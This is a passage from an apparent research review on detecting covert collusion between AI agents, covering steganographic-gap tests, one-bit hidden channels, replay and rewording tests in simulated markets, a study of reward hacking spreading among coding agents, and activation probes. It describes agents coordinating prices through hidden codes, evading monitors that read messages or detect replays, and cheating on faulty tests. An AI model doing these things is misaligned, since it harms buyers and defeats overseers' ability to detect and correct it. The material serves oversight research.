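Anwar and colleagues propose a test that does not need a distribution of innocent messages. A hidden message should help an agent that can decode it more than one that cannot. They therefore compare the suspected receiver with a *sentinel*, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. Both attempt the same task with and without the message, and the *steganographic gap* is the difference in how much the message helps them:

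$$\Delta = (\text{receiver's score with message} - \text{without}) - (\text{sentinel's score with message} - \text{without})$$

In the stock example, the task would be to determine whether A is short. Without the post, both models are right half the time. With it, the receiver is always right, while the sentinel is still right only half the time. The gap is 50 percentage points, although the transfer entropy from A's posts to B's actions is zero. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 1, which means that only the receiver could use the message.

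Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models trained to track a coin while using code words for heads and tails. Reading the reasoning improved the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel knew none of the four code words, 0.29 when it knew two, and close to zero when the sentinel and receiver were the same model.

The choice of sentinel affects the result. A smaller model used as the sentinel sometimes gained more from lightly encoded reasoning than the receiver did, because it was worse at the task without help, and this made the gap negative. When the sentinel had more time to reason, it began to work out the code, which reduced the gap.

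Innocent differences in knowledge could also produce a gap. If A posts "same as last week", a receiver that remembers last week will learn more than a sentinel that doesn't. The two models therefore need the same background information, apart from the suspected code.

The gap also depends on the task. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the letters in a model's reasoning but not the digits. The gap was near zero when the task was to answer the original question, because the numbers contained most of what the models needed, but it was large when the task was to find remarks about being under evaluation. Similarly, a monitor that tests only whether B can learn A's stock could miss a hidden message about A's next price.

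A gap of zero doesn't rule out harmful information either. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality. The summaries didn't mention nationality but still allowed a biased decision. The sentinel could use the tone as well as the receiver could, so there was no positive gap. The plain-text posts on the OpenAI agents' message board would probably also score about zero, since any capable model could read them.

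These experiments used artificial codes because current models have only limited steganographic skill. They mostly tested whether a model could use its own reasoning. Anwar and colleagues say the method extends easily to messages between agents, but they did not test this. The method also requires more than a log, since someone has to replay the message to both models, observe their responses safely, and see an effect soon enough to measure it.

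### Why one bit can be enough

If hidden messages are hard to rule out, an operator might settle for showing that any hidden flow of information is small. Schroeder de Witt argues that the size of the flow may be a poor guide to the harm. The argument starts from a problem the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1973, in which a program processes a customer's confidential data and sends the program's owner a bill. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount. Lampson suggested reducing the capacity of any such channel that cannot be removed, so that the owner can learn at most the capacity per message multiplied by the number of messages.

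Schroeder de Witt accepts this limit on information but points out that capable agents can choose what to send. If both agents already understand which fact would be most damaging, the message needs to carry only the answer. It takes at most one bit to convey whether someone has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan.

With one bit, the two sellers could settle whether to both raise their prices from the competitive level of 1.47 to the monopoly level of 1.92, which would cost buyers an extra 45 cents per unit in every remaining round. Averaged over 300 rounds, one bit is about 0.003 bits per round, which is less than the average transfer entropy estimate of 0.005 bits for unrelated sellers.

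Schroeder de Witt's argument is about what agents could do, not how often they do it. Limiting information still limits harm if the sender does not choose its messages strategically, if the agents lack the shared knowledge to settle on a damaging fact, or if the channel can carry less information than that fact contains. It also helps when the harm requires a lot of data, since a channel that can carry only a few bits is little use for copying a customer database.

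For some tasks, an operator can keep the hidden information in each message below one bit by restricting what agents may send. Pandey and colleagues replaced each free-text message with a standard form that gave one of the 16 destinations or a rejection, which didn't change any of the receiving agent's decisions. They proved that the number of bits such a message reveals about a private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 is at most twice the routing error rate, even if the receiver has a secret key. In their experiment, this limit was about 0.028 bits per message.

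The method doesn't suit agents that need free text, and small leaks could add up over many messages. In the two-seller market, the operator could replace public posts with a short menu of standard announcements. But the sellers would still see each other's prices, and prices can carry a code too, as the last three digits of US West's bids did.

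## Replaying logged prompts and randomising exposure

A log may not show whether Seller B copies Seller A's last price or reads the same news later, but anyone who can rerun B can find out. They take a prompt B received, change only A's last price, from 1.90 to 1.50, and send the edited prompt to a fresh copy of B. B's price will fall if it copies A and stay the same if it follows the news.

In a replay test, the tester edits A's price in a logged prompt and compares B's replies to the original and edited versions. The logged price was influenced by things such as the news, A's costs or the stage of the market. These didn't influence the edited price, because the tester chose it. Apart from randomness in B's replies, only the edit can explain a change in what B does. Autocorrelation and drift don't affect the comparison, since both replies come from the same round.

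A replay can also supply evidence that the log lacks. If both sellers have held their price at 1.92 from the start, replaying B's prompt with A's price changed to 1.60 shows how B would react to a cut that A never made.

### Signalling and listening

The method grew out of research on agents that learn to communicate. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguished *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, where a message changes another agent's behaviour. Lazaridou and Baroni point out in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) that signalling does not guarantee communication, because the receiver may ignore informative messages.

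Lowe and colleagues found that an agent's messages can predict its next action without influencing the other agent. They trained pairs of agents that exchanged messages and then each chose an action, with payoffs that changed every round. In games with two actions per player, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action averaged 0.20, well above the level for random messages, as if the agents were announcing their moves. The researchers then trained new pairs in which a random message replaced every real one before the other agent saw it. The mutual information between the real messages and the sender's actions was still 0.20, because the same layers of the neural network produced both. When separate networks produced them, it fell to 0.03.

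Comparing A's messages with B's actions can fail to detect that B is listening. Suppose A truthfully announces its move and B picks the best reply, which depends on the round's payoffs. B uses every announcement, but over many rounds it may choose each action equally often whichever message it received, so the mutual information between messages and actions is zero. Lowe and colleagues therefore hold the round fixed, substitute each possible message and measure how B's action probabilities change. They call this the causal influence of communication. In their games, the message had almost no effect on the other agent's action in at least 89 percent of cases.

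Natasha Jaques and colleagues developed a closely related measure at the same time and used it in training, rewarding agents for influencing one another. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, restates it as a comparison between B's behaviour after the actual message and its average behaviour over the messages A could have sent:

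$$\text{influence of } m = D\Big(p(b \mid m, s)\,\Big\|\,\sum_{m'} p(m' \mid s)\,p(b \mid m', s)\Big)$$

Here $D$ is relative entropy, $b$ is B's action, $s$ is the situation and $m'$ ranges over the messages A could send. The measure is *counterfactual* because it uses messages that A did not send. Suppose A is equally likely to send either of two messages, and B holds its price 90 percent of the time after one and 10 percent of the time after the other. B holds its price 50 percent of the time on average, so either message has an influence of 0.53 bits.

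The replacement message has to be plausible. Lowe and colleagues warn against blanking messages, because neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. An agent may fail when the messages it receives are blanked, even if they contained nothing useful.

### The partner-outsider test

Honest sellers also react to what their rivals post, so showing that B responds to A does not reveal a hidden channel. Denamganaï's test, published in October 2026, changes the wording of a message but keeps its meaning. An ordinary reader should respond to both versions in much the same way, but an agent following a code in the wording should respond differently.

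In the test market, three sellers and three buyers, all running DeepSeek v4-flash, trade for ten hours. Each seller sets an asking price every hour and may send a message that the other sellers read an hour later. In the markets with a code, sellers A and B have private instructions that a message from A starting with S means "hold your price" and one starting with L means "lower it". A script writes A's messages. It chooses one of eight remarks about the market, each with an S version and an L version that mean the same thing, and picks the version at random.

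The test then works as follows:

1. Choose a logged prompt in which B had just received a message from A. Denamganaï drew 40 of the 90 suitable prompts for each kind of market.
2. Have another language model reword A's message without changing its meaning.
3. Send the original prompt to a fresh copy of B five times, then another five times, and send the reworded version five times.
4. Do the same with an *outsider*, a copy of the same model that receives B's role and the public history but not B's private instructions, memory or notes.
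5. Sort each reply by whether it lowers, holds, raises or withdraws the asking price, and calculate the total variation distance between the replies to the original and reworded messages.
6. Subtract the distance between the two sets of replies to the original, which is the noise.
7. Subtract the outsider's result from B's.

In symbols, with TV for total variation distance,

$$\text{listening} = \text{TV}(\text{original}, \text{reworded}) - \text{TV}(\text{original}, \text{original again})$$

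$$\text{gap} = \text{listening}_{\text{partner}} - \text{listening}_{\text{outsider}}$$

and both are averages over the 40 prompts. Suppose B holds its price in all five replies to the original message, in four of the next five, and in only one of the five replies to the reworded message. The distances are 0.8 and 0.2, so B's listening score is 0.6. If the outsider raises its price in five, four and four replies, both of its distances are 0.2 and its score is zero. The gap is 0.6.

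The noise correction matters because five replies are a small sample. If an agent chose between two actions by tossing a coin, the average distance between two sets of five replies to the same prompt would be about 0.25. Without the correction, a partner would look like a colluder just because its replies varied more than the outsider's.

### Results in five kinds of market

Denamganaï ran ten markets of each kind. An LLM monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, also read the messages in every market and judged whether the sellers were colluding.

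| Market | Gap (95% interval) | Flagged by the monitor reading all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to collude | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| A and B share a reward | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, and A states its intention openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention, in hours when they agree | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
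| The same markets, in hours when they conflict | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 |

The gap distinguishes markets with a code from those without one, even when A's plain words contradict the code. The replays seem faithful to the original runs. B's most common reply to the unchanged prompt matched its logged action 84 percent of the time in the earlier markets and 92 percent in the later ones.

Nearly all of the gap comes from the partner, B. In the first comparison, B's listening score was 0.62 with the code and the outsider's was 0.00, so B's score alone would have been enough. The outsider is more useful when the rewording changes a message's meaning. If "I am holding my price" became "I may hold my price", both agents would probably react, and subtracting the outsider's score would remove much of the error.

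The outsider's result of zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because the outsider raised its price in 89 percent of its replies to the unchanged messages and so had little room to react. Denamganaï therefore also compared each agent's replies with its own usual price. In markets with a code, the gaps were then between 0.39 and 0.64, and the intervals for the other markets still included zero. The evidence that the outsider pays attention to messages at all is weaker. When A stated its intention openly, changing the meaning of its message moved the outsider's replies by only 0.05, with an interval that barely excluded zero. The comparison with its usual price gave 0.14.

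The message-reading monitor could not tell the markets apart. When it read only A's messages, it answered "no" in all 50. It could not have detected the code this way, because the script made A's messages equally likely with and without it. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets in which nobody had instructions to collude. The sellers there talked openly about price floors, so some of these flags may be correct if the definition of collusion takes buyers' interests into account. But the monitor never named A and B as the pair, whereas a replay test starts from a particular sender and receiver.

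The same approach should work for the keyed message about A's stock, where the transfer entropy from A's messages to B's prices was zero. With the key in B's replayed prompt, flipping the hidden bit would change B's price.

### What rewording cannot reveal

A code carried by a message's meaning survives rewording. Suppose A mentions demand when B should hold its price and supply when B should cut it. The reworded message keeps the topic, so B responds the same way. Denamganaï gives a proof sketch that the gap is always zero if both listeners respond only to meaning and the rewording is perfect. Replacing the message with one on the other topic would reveal B's reaction to the topic. But an honest seller with its own stock records might also react more strongly to a mention of supply than an outsider would.

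The test does not help detect collusion through incentives, as in the markets with a shared reward and neutral messages, because the wording contains nothing to remove. A tester could edit the rival's prices instead, as in the example of the 1.60 price cut, but would still need a benchmark to tell collusion from competition.

Denamganaï assumes that the colluders do not know about the test. If B could confirm each message with A through another channel, it could detect A's absence during replays and behave like an honest seller in all of them. The test also edits only the latest message, so it could miss an arrangement that depends on earlier ones. An outsider running the same model might have learned the same code in training, which would shrink the gap.

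These results come from one model and an easy code that the agents were told to use. They don't show that an AI seller would invent such a code or keep it secret. A private convention can also be innocent, like the shorthand two colleagues use for product names. An investigator can use a positive gap to identify which agent responds to the convention, but not to determine whether the rules permit it.

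### Assigning what agents see

A replay tests one decision at a time. To learn how behaviour spreads through a group over many rounds, researchers can run the group and control what each agent sees. In the two-seller market, the operator could randomly choose each round whether B receives A's post before or after setting its price. This varies B's exposure from round to round instead of closing the channel for a whole run.

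Suppose B raises its price in 60 percent of the 150 rounds in which the post comes first, and in 40 percent of the other 150. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 2,000. Shared news cannot explain it, because the coin is unrelated to the news, and neither can B's autocorrelation, because each toss is independent of the others. The comparison could still understate the effect, since a post that arrives late may influence B in the next round.

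*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) applied this idea to cheating among AI agents that write code. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing its design, sample size and analysis in advance. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and instructions not to tailor the program to the tests. Honest agents failed the faulty test or reported it, while cheating agents wrote code that passed it anyway. In most experiments, the agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

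| Comparison | Share that cheated | What decided the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the record, or none | 96% and 44% | Vaid |
| A cheat marked as accepted, or the same cheat with its acceptance reversed after an audit | 96% and 68% | Vaid |
| Six honest teammates who failed, or an empty record | 14% and 0% | Vaid |
| Honest agents silent, or posting warnings, in networks of 256 | 30% and 12% after three rounds | Vaid, for whole networks |
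| A teammate's accepted cheat in a live record, or only honest work | 94% and 4% | What teammates had done |
| At least one cheating neighbour in a network of 256, or none | 44% and 2% | Mostly what neighbours had done |

The first four rows are causal comparisons because Vaid chose the conditions and used new sessions of the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, in each. Nothing about an agent could determine which condition it entered, which is what random assignment is meant to ensure. Agents in one network affect one another, so the sample size for the network comparison is the 12 networks, not the number of agents in them.

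The last two rows are observational, so they have the problems of any passive test. Teammates work on the same problem, and some problems probably tempt every agent to cheat, so a teammate's cheat is a sign of a tempting problem as well as an influence. The difference was 90 percentage points in the live records and 52 points when Vaid planted the cheats. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the shared problem may not explain the whole gap.

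The difference between 44 and 2 percent in the networks needs the same caution. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. Of the remaining 191 live agents, at most six (about 3 percent) could see the planted cheat. Yet 11 percent cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, so most of those agents were not copying it directly. Some may have cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail, as in the third row of the table. The problem also mattered a great deal, since none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. If the 2 percent includes those agents, part of the difference is due to the problem.

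The planted records are strong evidence that exposure can spread cheating, though not equally in every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments do not show how much of the spread through the networks came from neighbours. They also show influence without agreement, because an agent can copy a cheat from a shared record without the other agent intending it.

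### Reading the models' internals

Investigators with access to the models can look for collusion in their *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Aaron Rose, Carissa Cullen and colleagues built a benchmark for this, NARCBench, and described it in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, first published in April 2026. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, to distinguish the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones, and combined the scores or activations of all the agents in a group in five ways.

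The benchmark has three tiers, each with two colluders and two honest agents. In Core, which supplies the training data, the agents discuss a decision and vote. Transfer uses unfamiliar tasks such as reviewing code and recommending shares. In Stego, one agent counts cards in blackjack and signals the count to a partner through ordinary table talk, using a code the two invented. The table gives the AUROC of the worst and best of the five methods.

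| Model | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 for all | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.73 to 0.93 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.58 to 0.86 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.56 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.99 |

The Stego results are impressive because LLM judges reading the conversations could not tell collusive games from honest ones unless they were given examples. However, the best method varied by model and tier, and an operator would have to choose one without knowing which would work best. The results also look weaker when false alarms must be rare. With Llama-3.1-70B on Transfer, the best method caught only 38 percent of collusion at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. On Stego, one method caught all of it at that rate, but there were only 20 honest games, and zero false alarms in 20 games is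 compatible with a true rate as high as 14 percent.

In all three tiers, the colluders had been instructed to collude. Rose and colleagues also applied the probes to 480 rounds in which two agents had to check each other's work, but a fault prevented the agents from sending enough of their work for a proper check. In 229 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. Three of the five methods did no better than chance at identifying these rounds, and the other two scored 0.64 and 0.73. The probes may have learned to recognise the instruction to collude, which would fit Mohsin and Rahman's finding that such a detector also flagged agents who refused. The labels may also explain the weak result, since approving work too readily could be poor judgement, and one agent cannot collude alone.

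Probes need the activations of every agent they monitor. A company that runs its own agents on open-weight models has them, and so does a provider for the models it hosts. The operator of a market between two firms usually doesn't have the activations of either firm's agents. Activations also do not establish that one agent's message caused another's action. The strictest definition Rose and colleagues give requires that removing a message would have prevented the collusive act. They used a weaker definition because checking this requires reruns, which are not always possible.

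*Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) combines activations with such reruns. Its agents bid in auctions and can pass internal states to one another without text. The monitor learns what normal states look like, then compares the receiver's bids with those in a matched run where the suspicious state is blocked or replaced by an ordinary one. The average AUROC was 0.99 when both agents used the same model and 0.85 when they used different ones. These figures pool hidden collusion with collusion in plain text, so they do not show how well the monitor detects the hidden kind alone. The test was also easy, because the researchers optimised the hidden code themselves and told the receiver to expect a private signal.

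### What each kind of test requires

| Test | Data | Access | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive tests of dependence, such as Granger tests and transfer entropy | Actions, messages and times over many rounds, and all shared inputs | The log | The log includes every common driver, behaviour is stable, and the suspected link produces variation |
| An LLM that reads messages | The messages | The log | The words reveal the coordination, and honest conversations look different |
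| Comparing what a receiver and a trusted model can decode | Messages, and the facts they may hide | Both models, and a way to question them | Both models have the same background knowledge, and the auditor asks about the right fact |
| Replay with a reworded message | The receiver's full prompts, including private instructions and notes | The same version of the receiver's model | Replays reproduce the original behaviour, rewording keeps the meaning but removes the code, and the agents do not recognise the test |
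| Randomised exposure | A record of what each agent saw and then did | Control over what agents see, in the live system or a copy | Effects do not leak between conditions, and a copy behaves like the live system |
| Probes on activations | Every agent's activations, and labelled examples of collusion | The models' internals, through their weights or their provider | Real collusion resembles the training examples |
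| Activations with matched reruns | Internal states passed between agents, and examples of normal ones | The models' internals, and the ability to block or replace a state | The matched run differs only in the suspected signal |
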